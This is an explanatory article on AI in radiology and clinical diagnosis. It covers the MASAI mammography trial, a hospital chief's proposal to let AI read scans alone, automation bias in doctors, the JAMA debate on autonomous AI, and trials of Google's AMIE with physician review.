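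Radiologists who feared for their jobs in 2016 probably still have them, but the work has become harder. Jeff Chang, who used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in a night shift, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of studies per radiologist keeps rising while the payment for each keeps falling, and that radiologists "get really, really burnt out". Chang has a reason to stress the problem because he co-founded Rad AI, which sells software to relieve it, but the caseload figures support his account.

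Hinton's advice may have put some students off. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of replacement will discourage medical students and so worsen the shortage. Others went into medicine anyway. One doctor was a third-year college student when Hinton made the forecast. Shortly after Hinton won the Nobel Prize, the doctor wrote about the forecast in The New Republic while in the second year of residency, the hospital training that follows medical school.

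American residency programmes in radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to Gans, and Reincke describes the specialty as one of the most competitive. The programmes therefore don't seem to have run short of applicants, even if the forecast put some students off. The total number of radiologists is a much poorer guide to the forecast's effect on students, because training takes so long that most radiologists now working chose the specialty before Hinton spoke. Someone who started medical school in 2016 and chose radiology would have needed four years there and five or six in residency, and would have qualified in 2025 at the earliest.

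### Why the jobs survived

Rising demand for scans is the simplest explanation. The US population has aged, and more people have health insurance than before the Affordable Care Act. AI may have added to the demand by making scans cheaper and faster to produce, the effect Hinton says he missed.

Whether that effect saves jobs depends on its size. If ten radiologists read 100,000 scans a year and software lets each of them read 40% more, about seven can read the same number of scans. If the number of scans rises by 25%, the hospital needs nine radiologists, and it needs all ten only if scans rise by 40%. In the last decade demand grew quickly and the software saved relatively little time, which favoured radiologists, but neither condition is permanent.

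Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and interventional radiologists perform procedures such as opening blocked arteries. Herpfer argues that when software automates one task, people spend more time on the others, and that a job disappears only when software can do all of it. The argument applies better to a hospital radiologist than to someone like Chang on his night shifts, or to the many who read scans remotely for several hospitals. For them, reading is most of the job, much as it was for Hinton's student.

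Many AI tools look for a single finding, such as a bleed in the brain, while a radiologist's report has to cover everything visible on the scan. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News that detection and triage software "can slow radiology down" because someone has to check which of its detections are real (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). Chang's company instead drafts the conclusions of the radiologist's report, which he says saves close to an hour per shift.

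Software that drafts whole reports is only now reaching regulators. In June 2026 Aidoc, an imaging AI company, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given its chest X-ray tool a "breakthrough" designation, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow Aidoc to sell the tool. Even this tool is meant to produce only preliminary text.

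Hospitals also have financial and legal reasons to keep radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read, so a hospital that let software read alone would lose income from those patients. It would also have no radiologist to share the blame if the software missed a cancer, and it is unclear how anyone would hold an AI responsible for a missed diagnosis.

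### How much the final say contributed

The payment rule is a strong form of the human final say, but for most of the decade it probably made little difference to the number of radiologists. A hospital allowed to use AI alone in 2018 would still have needed someone to read the rest of the scan after the software had looked for a bleed. The rule prevents replacement only where software can do a complete job, and until recently radiology had few such jobs.

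The rule that a physician must read every scan affected who benefited from rising demand. When the number of scans rose 25%, so did the number of readings for physicians. Without the rule, hospitals might gradually have given simple cases to software as it improved, and used the savings to cope with the shortage. Because training places limit the number of radiologists, the rule may have done more to keep their pay high than to keep them employed. National totals alone can't separate these effects, but comparing countries or insurers with different payment rules would give a better answer.

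The rule also doesn't specify how long a reading must take, so a hurried reading satisfies it as well as a careful one. Radiologists have no say in how many scans arrive in an hour.

### A hospital chief's proposal to let AI read alone

The rule matters more now that some hospital managers think the software is good enough. On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs the eleven-hospital NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a business forum that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". He said the obstacle was regulation. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that he asked other hospital chiefs why they shouldn't press New York State to let AI read images "without a radiologist".

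Katz was thinking mainly of breast screening. Software would do the first reading, and radiologists would check only the images it marked as abnormal. He expected major savings and better access to screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said this approach would be "a game-changer". David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said the AI his hospitals use was better than human readers. He said that when it cleared a woman who was not at high risk, it was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

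Under this proposal, a radiologist would have the final say only on mammograms the software flagged. She could overrule a false alarm, but she would never see the mammogram if the software missed a cancer. The software would clear the other women autonomously, and nearly all the savings would come from them because the great majority of screening mammograms are normal.

Radiologists answered angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that "confidently uninformed hospital administrators are a danger to patients" and that AI-only readings would immediately cause harm and deaths. At a radiology conference in April, Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health services, which Katz used to run, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. AuntMinnie's opinion article *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove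 risk* argued that the risk would move to patients, and noted that about half of American radiologists already use AI in some way.

Both sides have money at stake, since hospitals want to spend less on the salaries that radiologists earn. Suhail's prediction of immediate deaths is hard to assess without data, and for screening mammograms the trial evidence described below makes it look too strong. Katz's mistake is close to Hinton's. He had a plausible case for one task but drew a conclusion about "a great deal of radiologists", most of whom spend their days on other kinds of scan.

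Europe may already have gone further than Katz proposed. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that the company Vara obtained certification in September 2026 for software that can report normal screening mammograms in 32 European countries without a radiologist reviewing them directly. Such certification lets a company sell a product for that purpose, but each screening programme still has to decide whether to use it that way.

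### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

The best evidence on AI in breast screening comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Most European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists look at every mammogram. The trial compared this with a system in which AI helped decide how many radiologists should read each one.

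Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported system worked:

1. A radiographer took the images in the usual way. Software called Transpara then gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with the scale set so that roughly a tenth of examinations would receive each score.
2. If the score was between 1 and 9, one radiologist read the mammogram. If it was 10, two did. The software put an extra flag on the 1% or so with the highest risk.
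3. The radiologist could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the images, but it hid these marks until the radiologist had read the images without them.
4. The radiologist either cleared the woman or recalled her for further tests. In a difficult case, two radiologists met and decided together.

For example, one woman might have a score of 4, so one radiologist reads her mammogram, sees nothing suspicious and clears her. Another woman has a score of 10, so two radiologists read hers. When they switch on the marks, they see a circle around a 5 mm lump with spiky edges. They recall her, and a biopsy confirms a small cancer that has not spread. The trial's report includes a real case like the second woman's. In the comparison group, two radiologists would have read both women's mammograms without any score or marks.

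The software couldn't recall or clear anyone, but radiologists had instructions to recall women with the extra flag unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial's designers also wanted the scores to influence radiologists. Radiologists tend to miss cancers when cancers are rare, so a high score was meant to make them look harder, and a low score to make them less likely to raise a false alarm.

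### What the trial found

The trial's results on cancers found at screening came out in 2025. Its main result concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, so the researchers first had to follow every woman for at least two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of cases.

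| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false positives. They recalled 83 more women and found cancer in 76 more. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was also higher, at 80.5% (338 of 420) with AI and 73.8% (262 of 355) without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

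The result for interval cancers is good but less dramatic. The trial was designed to show that they would be at most 20% more common with AI. There were 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its target. Lund University's headline, "fewer missed cancer cases", is correct about the count, but the difference was eleven cases and could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, also calls the fall non-significant, though the panel is enthusiastic about the trial overall.

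AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, appeared over the next two years. If most of the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, and some perhaps never. Finding a cancer two years early can spare a woman harsher treatment, but finding one that would never have troubled her, which doctors call overdiagnosis, exposes her to unnecessary surgery.

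The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into the surrounding tissue, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, still confined to where they began, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade kind, which is the most likely to be harmless. But none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. It is still unknown whether AI-supported screening saves lives.

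The trial also used only one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country where radiologists recall unusually few women. Most of the sixteen radiologists had read mammograms for more than five years. A programme with less experienced readers might get worse results, or might benefit more from the AI.

### Final authority survived while human readings fell

Radiologists made every recall decision in MASAI, and they often overrode the software. It gave 655 examinations an extra flag. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all 655 would have sent about 400 more women for further tests, in addition to the 1,110 who had them. Hernström and colleagues conclude that it is important for radiologists to have the final decision, because this kept false positives low.

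This is some of the best evidence in medicine that a final say can be meaningful review. The radiologists examined the images, could disagree with the AI, and often did. How good their decisions were depends on how many of those 400 or so women later developed cancer, but specificity did not fall and interval cancers did not rise.

The same radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, an average of 1.15 per mammogram instead of 2.07. The difference was 48,444 readings. Most of the trial's radiologists read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. At 5,000 a year, one person would take nearly ten years to do that many readings. The trial counted readings, not hours, so the time saved may have been smaller if radiologists took longer over a mammogram that nobody else would check.

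So a radiologist still decided every case, as the rule required, but the human work of reading fell by almost half. In Sweden the saving came from removing the second reviewer, whereas the first section's imaginary clinics, where one doctor with software did the work of five, relied on shorter reviews. Requiring a radiologist to decide every case does not determine how many colleagues also review it.

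Some authority also shifted, though less visibly. The software's score determined which women in the AI group had a single reader, and about 92% did. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's images, and either could flag a cancer. A woman in the AI group with a score of 4, for example, had only one reader, although no radiologist had looked at her images and decided that a second was unnecessary. Radiologists had helped to design the trial and set the thresholds, so the profession had made that decision in advance for everyone. The AMA now claims a similar role for doctors in deciding which work can safely be handed to technology.

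In Sweden, the drop in readings looks more like relief than a threat, because breast radiologists are in short supply there, as in many countries. Jessie Gommers, lead author on the trial's final results, told AJMC's *Change is Coming* that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks and shorten patients' waiting times. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the system, according to Lund University. But the trial did not track what happened to jobs. In a region with enough radiologists, a manager could use the same result to justify not replacing one who retires.

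The obvious next step is to remove the single reader as well. If about seven in ten examinations scored between 1 and 7, as the scale was designed to produce, letting the software clear those alone would have eliminated roughly another 37,000 readings, three-fifths of those that remained. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. An American hospital that wants savings comparable to Sweden's has to remove the only human reader, which helps explain why Katz went straight to proposing that.

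MASAI doesn't test that step, because no woman in the trial had her mammogram cleared by software alone, and the results cannot show how many cancers the single readers caught in women with low scores. They do help put Lubarsky's figure of 3 errors in 10,000 in context. In the Swedish trial, between 15 and 18 women in every 10,000 developed an interval cancer, even with experienced radiologists involved. Software may do better among women at lower risk, but a figure so far below the Swedish one suggests a shorter follow-up or a narrower definition of error.

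An earlier Swedish study came closer to supporting replacement. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm reported in 2023 that AI with one radiologist, and even AI alone, performed about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie. Fredrik Strand, the senior author, said AI could now "assist and replace" radiologists' readings in breast screening. But two radiologists met to discuss the examinations the AI found suspicious, so the study is stronger evidence for giving up some first readings than for giving up the human decision to recall patients.

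### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

In MASAI, radiologists supported by AI did better than those without it. An older and very different experiment found no such benefit. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to diagnose real past cases from chest X-rays, to learn how they use AI predictions.

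The 227 participants saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI gave a probability for each possible condition, such as a 70% chance of fluid around the lungs. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy by comparing the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

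The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their performance on average, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions. They improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was unsure. The predictions also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hindered those who were already confident. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate.

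Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the economists call automation neglect and which is related to algorithm aversion. This error alone would only have reduced the AI's benefit. The more damaging error was to treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, when both came largely from the same image.

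Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises her estimate to 60%. The AI also gives 60%. If it found separate evidence, she should combine the two and raise her estimate to about 69%. But if it responded to the same shadow, she has learned almost nothing new and should stay near 60%. Going up to 69% anyway would count the shadow twice and make her too sure of a weak finding, so she might treat a patient who isn't ill.

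Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI without a radiologist. Very few should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction and then makes the final decision, which is the arrangement that the World Medical Association and most hospitals prefer. If radiologists used the predictions better, many more cases should go to the radiologist and AI together, so the finding supports training radiologists as much as it supports automation.

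The experiment is now dated. Its AI was from 2019, and the radiologists had little experience with it and were not told whether their answers were right. Their advantage from knowing the clinical history may also be shrinking, since newer systems can read a patient's records. The finding that radiologists gave the AI too little weight has held up better. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people use AI recommendations, also found this automation neglect. Its participants kept giving weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

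MASAI's design probably contributed to its better result. Its radiologists worked with the system for months and found out whether the women they recalled had cancer. The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers may have learned to use the AI and come to trust it. The software also directed extra attention to the riskiest examinations and marked a particular spot for the radiologist to inspect, which gave her more to check than a probability would.

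More trust is not always an improvement, though. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in ordinary hospital work. Their disagreements with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. This could mean that they learned when the AI was right, or that they slipped into automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

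The same study found that radiologists accepted the AI's result more readily when it reported no clot than when it reported one. Yet follow-up scans were more likely to confirm their judgment when they diagnosed a clot the AI had not reported than when they dismissed one it had. Katz would take the negative cases away from radiologists altogether, on the grounds that the software had found nothing, though these are the cases where their disagreements were most valuable.

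## Diagnostic trials: when a doctor's review helps and when it harms

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay arguing that a doctor's review may soon make AI care worse. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* is by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser on health policy; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, where Emanuel is a professor; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and his son Neal Khosla. If they are right, giving doctors the final say would harm the patients it is meant to protect and lose its main justification.

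The essay is about the thinking part of medicine. Its authors hold that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already rival or outperform licensed physicians at five tasks:

1. drawing medically relevant information out of a patient
2. making a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms
3. choosing diagnostic tests
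4. prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
5. managing chronic diseases

Autonomous AI is predicted to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) give the main figures from the studies they cite.

| Task | AI alone | Physicians | Setting |
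|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the patient's complaint | 97% rated favourably | 50% | 159 simulated consultations |
| Naming the right diagnosis first | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of them | Written accounts of complex cases |
| Choosing tests | $2,396 per case | $2,963 per case | 56 difficult written cases |
| Recommending the best treatment | 77.1% | 67.1% | 461 real patient visits |
| Reaching the right insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days | Randomised trial in type 2 diabetes |

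Only the last two rows involve people who were receiving care at the time, and adjusting insulin is a narrow task with a numerical target. In the study of test costs, the AI also reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as the physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which no doctor would do on a puzzling case.

*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) argues that radiology is an exception and that AI and doctors work best together there, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. The Swedish mammography trial fits that exception, although it did not test the software alone.

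Two of the essay's authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* called the journal's editors "either stupid, conflicted or both" for publishing the essay. Companies like Curai would gain if laws and insurers stopped requiring a doctor, just as doctors gain from the requirement, so it makes sense to look at the studies themselves.

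### When a second look pays

Even if AI outperforms doctors, the argument that they should stop checking it depends on the further claim that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors, and that as AI improves, a correction is more likely to be a mistake.

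A small formula makes the claim precise. Say the AI is right with probability p. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share f of its right answers. Review then adds (1 − p)c correct answers and removes pf, so it helps only if

(1 − p)c > pf

In an invented example, an AI is right for 920 of 1,000 patients (p = 0.92), and the reviewing doctor corrects half of its 80 errors (c = 0.5), so 40 more patients get a right answer. If she also changes 3% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, 28 patients lose out, so the review helps overall. If she changes 10% of them, 92 patients lose out, and the number of right answers falls from 920 to 868. The gains and losses balance when she changes about 4.3% of them (f ≈ 0.043).

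The table shows how much room for error a reviewer has as the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy (p) | Highest tolerable f if she corrects half its errors | Highest tolerable f if she corrects a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 13% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 92% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

Emanuel's figure of 99.9% corresponds to the bottom row, where even a doctor who catches half the AI's errors can spoil only one right answer in 2,000 before review does more harm than good. But his conclusion follows only if f, the share of right answers that doctors spoil, stays roughly the same as the AI improves. Doctors who learn that a system is nearly always right may overrule it less often, but they may also catch fewer of its errors.

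Under the formula, a doctor who is less accurate than the AI overall can still help if she makes different mistakes and knows when to object. Medical Economics mentions chess as a possible model for medicine, and in chess, humans improved the play of stronger computers for some years. No unaided human has beaten an unaided computer since 2005, but AI alone overtook the best teams of humans and computers only by 2017.

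Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If each error the doctor catches is a missed heart attack and each right answer she spoils leads to an unnecessary blood test, she can spoil many more right answers before her review does more harm than good. If a caught error counts four times as much as a spoiled answer, the break-even point at 92% accuracy rises from 4.3% to about 17%. None of the trials below weights errors this way.

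### Doctors who ask the AI for advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known trial in this debate, though it is already dated. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual reference sources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, picked the most likely and proposed up to three next steps.

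Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That 92% is a score for written reasoning, not the share of patients GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. Graders gave no points for blank entries, so a chatbot that fills in every box can earn points that a hurried doctor loses. The score also comes from only three runs through the six cases, using a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. The doctors received no such help with prompting, and 9 of the 25 who had access to GPT-4 had used a model of this kind once or never.

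The trial is also too weak as evidence against review to support the *JAMA* essay's argument, because no doctor in it reviewed GPT-4's answer. They wrote their own answers, asking the chatbot whatever they liked. They may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first impression or dismissed good suggestions, but as Sánchez points out, the trial tested none of these explanations. In a companion trial of treatment decisions, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, doctors who had the same chatbot scored higher than those who did not.

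Broader evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments with humans and AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing the two improved results when humans alone had outperformed the AI, but when the AI had been ahead, the pair did worse than the AI alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

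Both findings use AI alone as the benchmark. A doctor with AI can do worse than AI alone but much better than a doctor without it, as happened in a newer trial with a newer model. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, a set of hard kidney cases. Doctors working alone included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for doctors who could revise their answers after seeing GPT-5's suggestion and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

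Bentegeac and colleagues also found that doctors switched to a correct answer in 85 of the 178 instances where they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Bad advice led doctors to change only one of 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one. So automation bias hardly occurred, and the doctors' main problem was ignoring good advice.

If these doctors had held the final say over an AI that would otherwise have acted alone, that habit would have made the results much worse. In 93 of the 178 instances, GPT-5's right answer never reached the final list, a loss of more than a third of all its right answers. The formula's f was far above any level at which review could help. But these doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and doctors who start from the AI's draft might behave quite differently.

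### Who goes first, and what happens when the AI is wrong

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) directly tested the effect of who answers first, the doctor or the AI. It used the cases and marking scheme from Goh and colleagues' trial, but with 70 different doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. One group of doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, and the AI then gave its own analysis and summarized where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

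Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, which was not a significant difference overall. The second group had scored 75% before seeing any AI output. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would matter most to a patient, doctors scored about 9 percentage points higher when the AI went first.

The AI alone averaged 87% in the trial's detailed results and 90% in its summary. Neither figure was significantly higher than the doctors' scores with AI, although a sample of only 30 AI answers could easily have been too small to detect a modest difference. A better workflow closed most of the gap between doctors using AI and the AI alone, with almost the same model that had been little use to doctors a year earlier. This seriously weakens the claim that adding a doctor to a better AI necessarily worsens the results.

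In the second group, the AI was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. This complicates the group's results, because an AI influenced by the doctor's answers is less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes.

If the AI goes first, a doctor who starts from its wrong answer may never abandon it. This trial could hardly reveal that danger because the AI's answers were mostly good. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured the harm from deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice. All the doctors had taken a course in using AI and could consult or ignore the advice. Half got sound advice on all six cases, and the other half got advice with errors in three of them.

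Doctors whose AI advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The gap was wider for their first-choice diagnosis, at 18.3 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measured the effect of wrong advice, although AI-Rx describes it as the effect of exposure to AI.

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, doctors' scores on those cases fell from about 85% to about 62%. The doctors therefore resisted much of the bad advice, but training did not stop them from accepting the rest. Their job may also have been easier than that of a reviewer in a clinic, because errors in half the cases gave them good reason to become suspicious. The reviewer in the illustration above would see 11 or 12 right answers for every wrong one.

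In these trials, the kidney doctors gave too little weight to good advice, and many of the doctors who saw planted errors gave too much weight to bad advice. Telling doctors to trust AI more would help with the first problem and worsen the second. Doctors need a way to tell which answers deserve trust, and they have little basis for judging when all they have is a confident paragraph from a chatbot.

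### AMIE and the doctor who signs

Google has built and tested an arrangement in which a doctor really does review the AI's work. The AI is the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a chatbot for medical consultations, and Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it works:

1. The patient types answers to AMIE's questions. AMIE takes a history, forms a provisional list of diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow it down.
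2. AMIE may not give this patient a diagnosis or recommend a treatment. A second program screens every reply and rewrites any that contains individual advice.
3. AMIE summarises the conversation, asks the patient to correct it and explains that a physician will look at the case.
4. It then writes a standard medical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient.
5. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript, at whatever time suits her. She can edit any part of the note. She then either sends the message, edited or not, or asks for a follow-up consultation.

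For example, a woman describes a week of burning stomach pain to AMIE on a Sunday evening and asks whether it is an ulcer. AMIE doesn't tell her, because a doctor has to approve any diagnosis before she hears it. On Monday a doctor reads the note, sees that she takes aspirin every day, adds a blood test to the plan and sends her the message.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran once with AMIE, once with a physician who had only a few years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians with less training than a doctor). All had to follow the same rule against giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and a separate panel of physicians judged the results.

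AMIE did better than both groups of clinicians. It asked about 64% of the warning signs that examiners thought important, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups. After review, its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the less experienced physicians.

The reviewers' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Edits to drafts written by people improved diagnoses more often, in 12 scenarios for the less experienced physicians and 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. This matches the prediction in the *JAMA* article that review helps a weaker first opinion and harms a stronger one.

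The panel rated the reviewers' decisions on AMIE's cases as appropriate only half the time, even though the reviews were meaningful by most standards. The reviewers were qualified, had the whole transcript, could change anything and spent about 60% as long on each case as a doctor would need for a full consultation by text. Time and authority may be necessary for a useful review, but they weren't enough here.

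The harm that the 13 worsened diagnoses would have done is less clear. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's wordy notes by cutting the reasons for the diagnosis, which could lower a panel's rating without changing any patient's treatment. The decline was smaller for treatment plans. Some edits were the kind that might save a life, such as adding that a patient needed more urgent care. In one case, AMIE's note did not mention that the patient might have to go into hospital. The reviewers were also new to the system, and Vedadi and colleagues think their study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

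### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a newer version of AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice. The patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. This time AMIE could tell patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to discuss with the clinician. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it, then spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. The clinician at the appointment received the transcript and a summary.

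Nobody had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis in the medical record. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%.

AMIE had far outperformed doctors in simulated consultations. In this study, physicians who did not know whose work they were judging rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians'. They found no significant difference in the appropriateness or safety of the treatment plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

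Unlike the doctors in the simulations, the clinicians had read AMIE's list of possible diagnoses and could examine or talk to the patient. The study suggests that AMIE's large lead over doctors typing to an actor can shrink a great deal once doctors work in their usual way and have the AI's notes, but it doesn't show that doctors alone are as good as AMIE.

The study was a cautious first test. The practice had already excluded emergencies, and the researchers left out pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Patients had to take part on a computer, not a phone. The study had no comparison group that went without AMIE. The clinicians did not see AMIE's treatment plans, so the study cannot show whether their review would have improved or worsened those plans.

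### The dispute over simulated cases

The *JAMA* essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from written cases and actors playing patients. Southwick reports that Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, said the claim about AI outperforming doctors "remains unproven" for that reason. Emanuel answers that the rules on regulation, liability and payment stand in the way of real trials. That is a fair complaint, but the evidence from such trials is still missing.

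Robert Wachter, a physician, ranks doctors aided by AI above AI alone in his book on AI in health care. He accepts that AI often beats doctors when given a tidy set of facts, and that doctors may then get in the way, but he objects that real patients usually don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which an AI did much worse at diagnosis when ordinary people described the case than when it received the case as written.

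*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who argue that people in the Oxford study were relaying someone else's symptoms from a script. One participant turned "the worst headache of my life" into a bad headache, and they argue that a patient with that headache would not have played it down. This seems right about the headache, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, but many real patients do play down their symptoms.

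The best evidence for critics of physician review comes from a study of 461 visits at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. An AI questioned real patients online and recommended treatment, and physicians then saw the patients with the AI's recommendations available. The physicians' recommendations were optimal 67.1% of the time and the AI's 77.1%. If the physicians had accepted the AI's advice in every case, about 46 more patients would have received an optimal recommendation.

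Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. The patients had simple complaints, mostly coughs and urinary symptoms. The AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases, and the experts who decided which recommendations were best knew which came from the AI. Busy doctors also may not have read the AI recommendations available to them. The study is much stronger evidence for letting AI handle routine infections when it is confident than for AI-only care in general.

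In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws on decades of attempts to improve hospital care and doubts that the right things are being measured. Ranji distinguishes processes, such as following a guideline, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Hospitals have often improved processes without improving outcomes. Similarly, an AI tool in Kenyan clinics led to better records of diagnoses and treatment plans but no fewer treatment failures.

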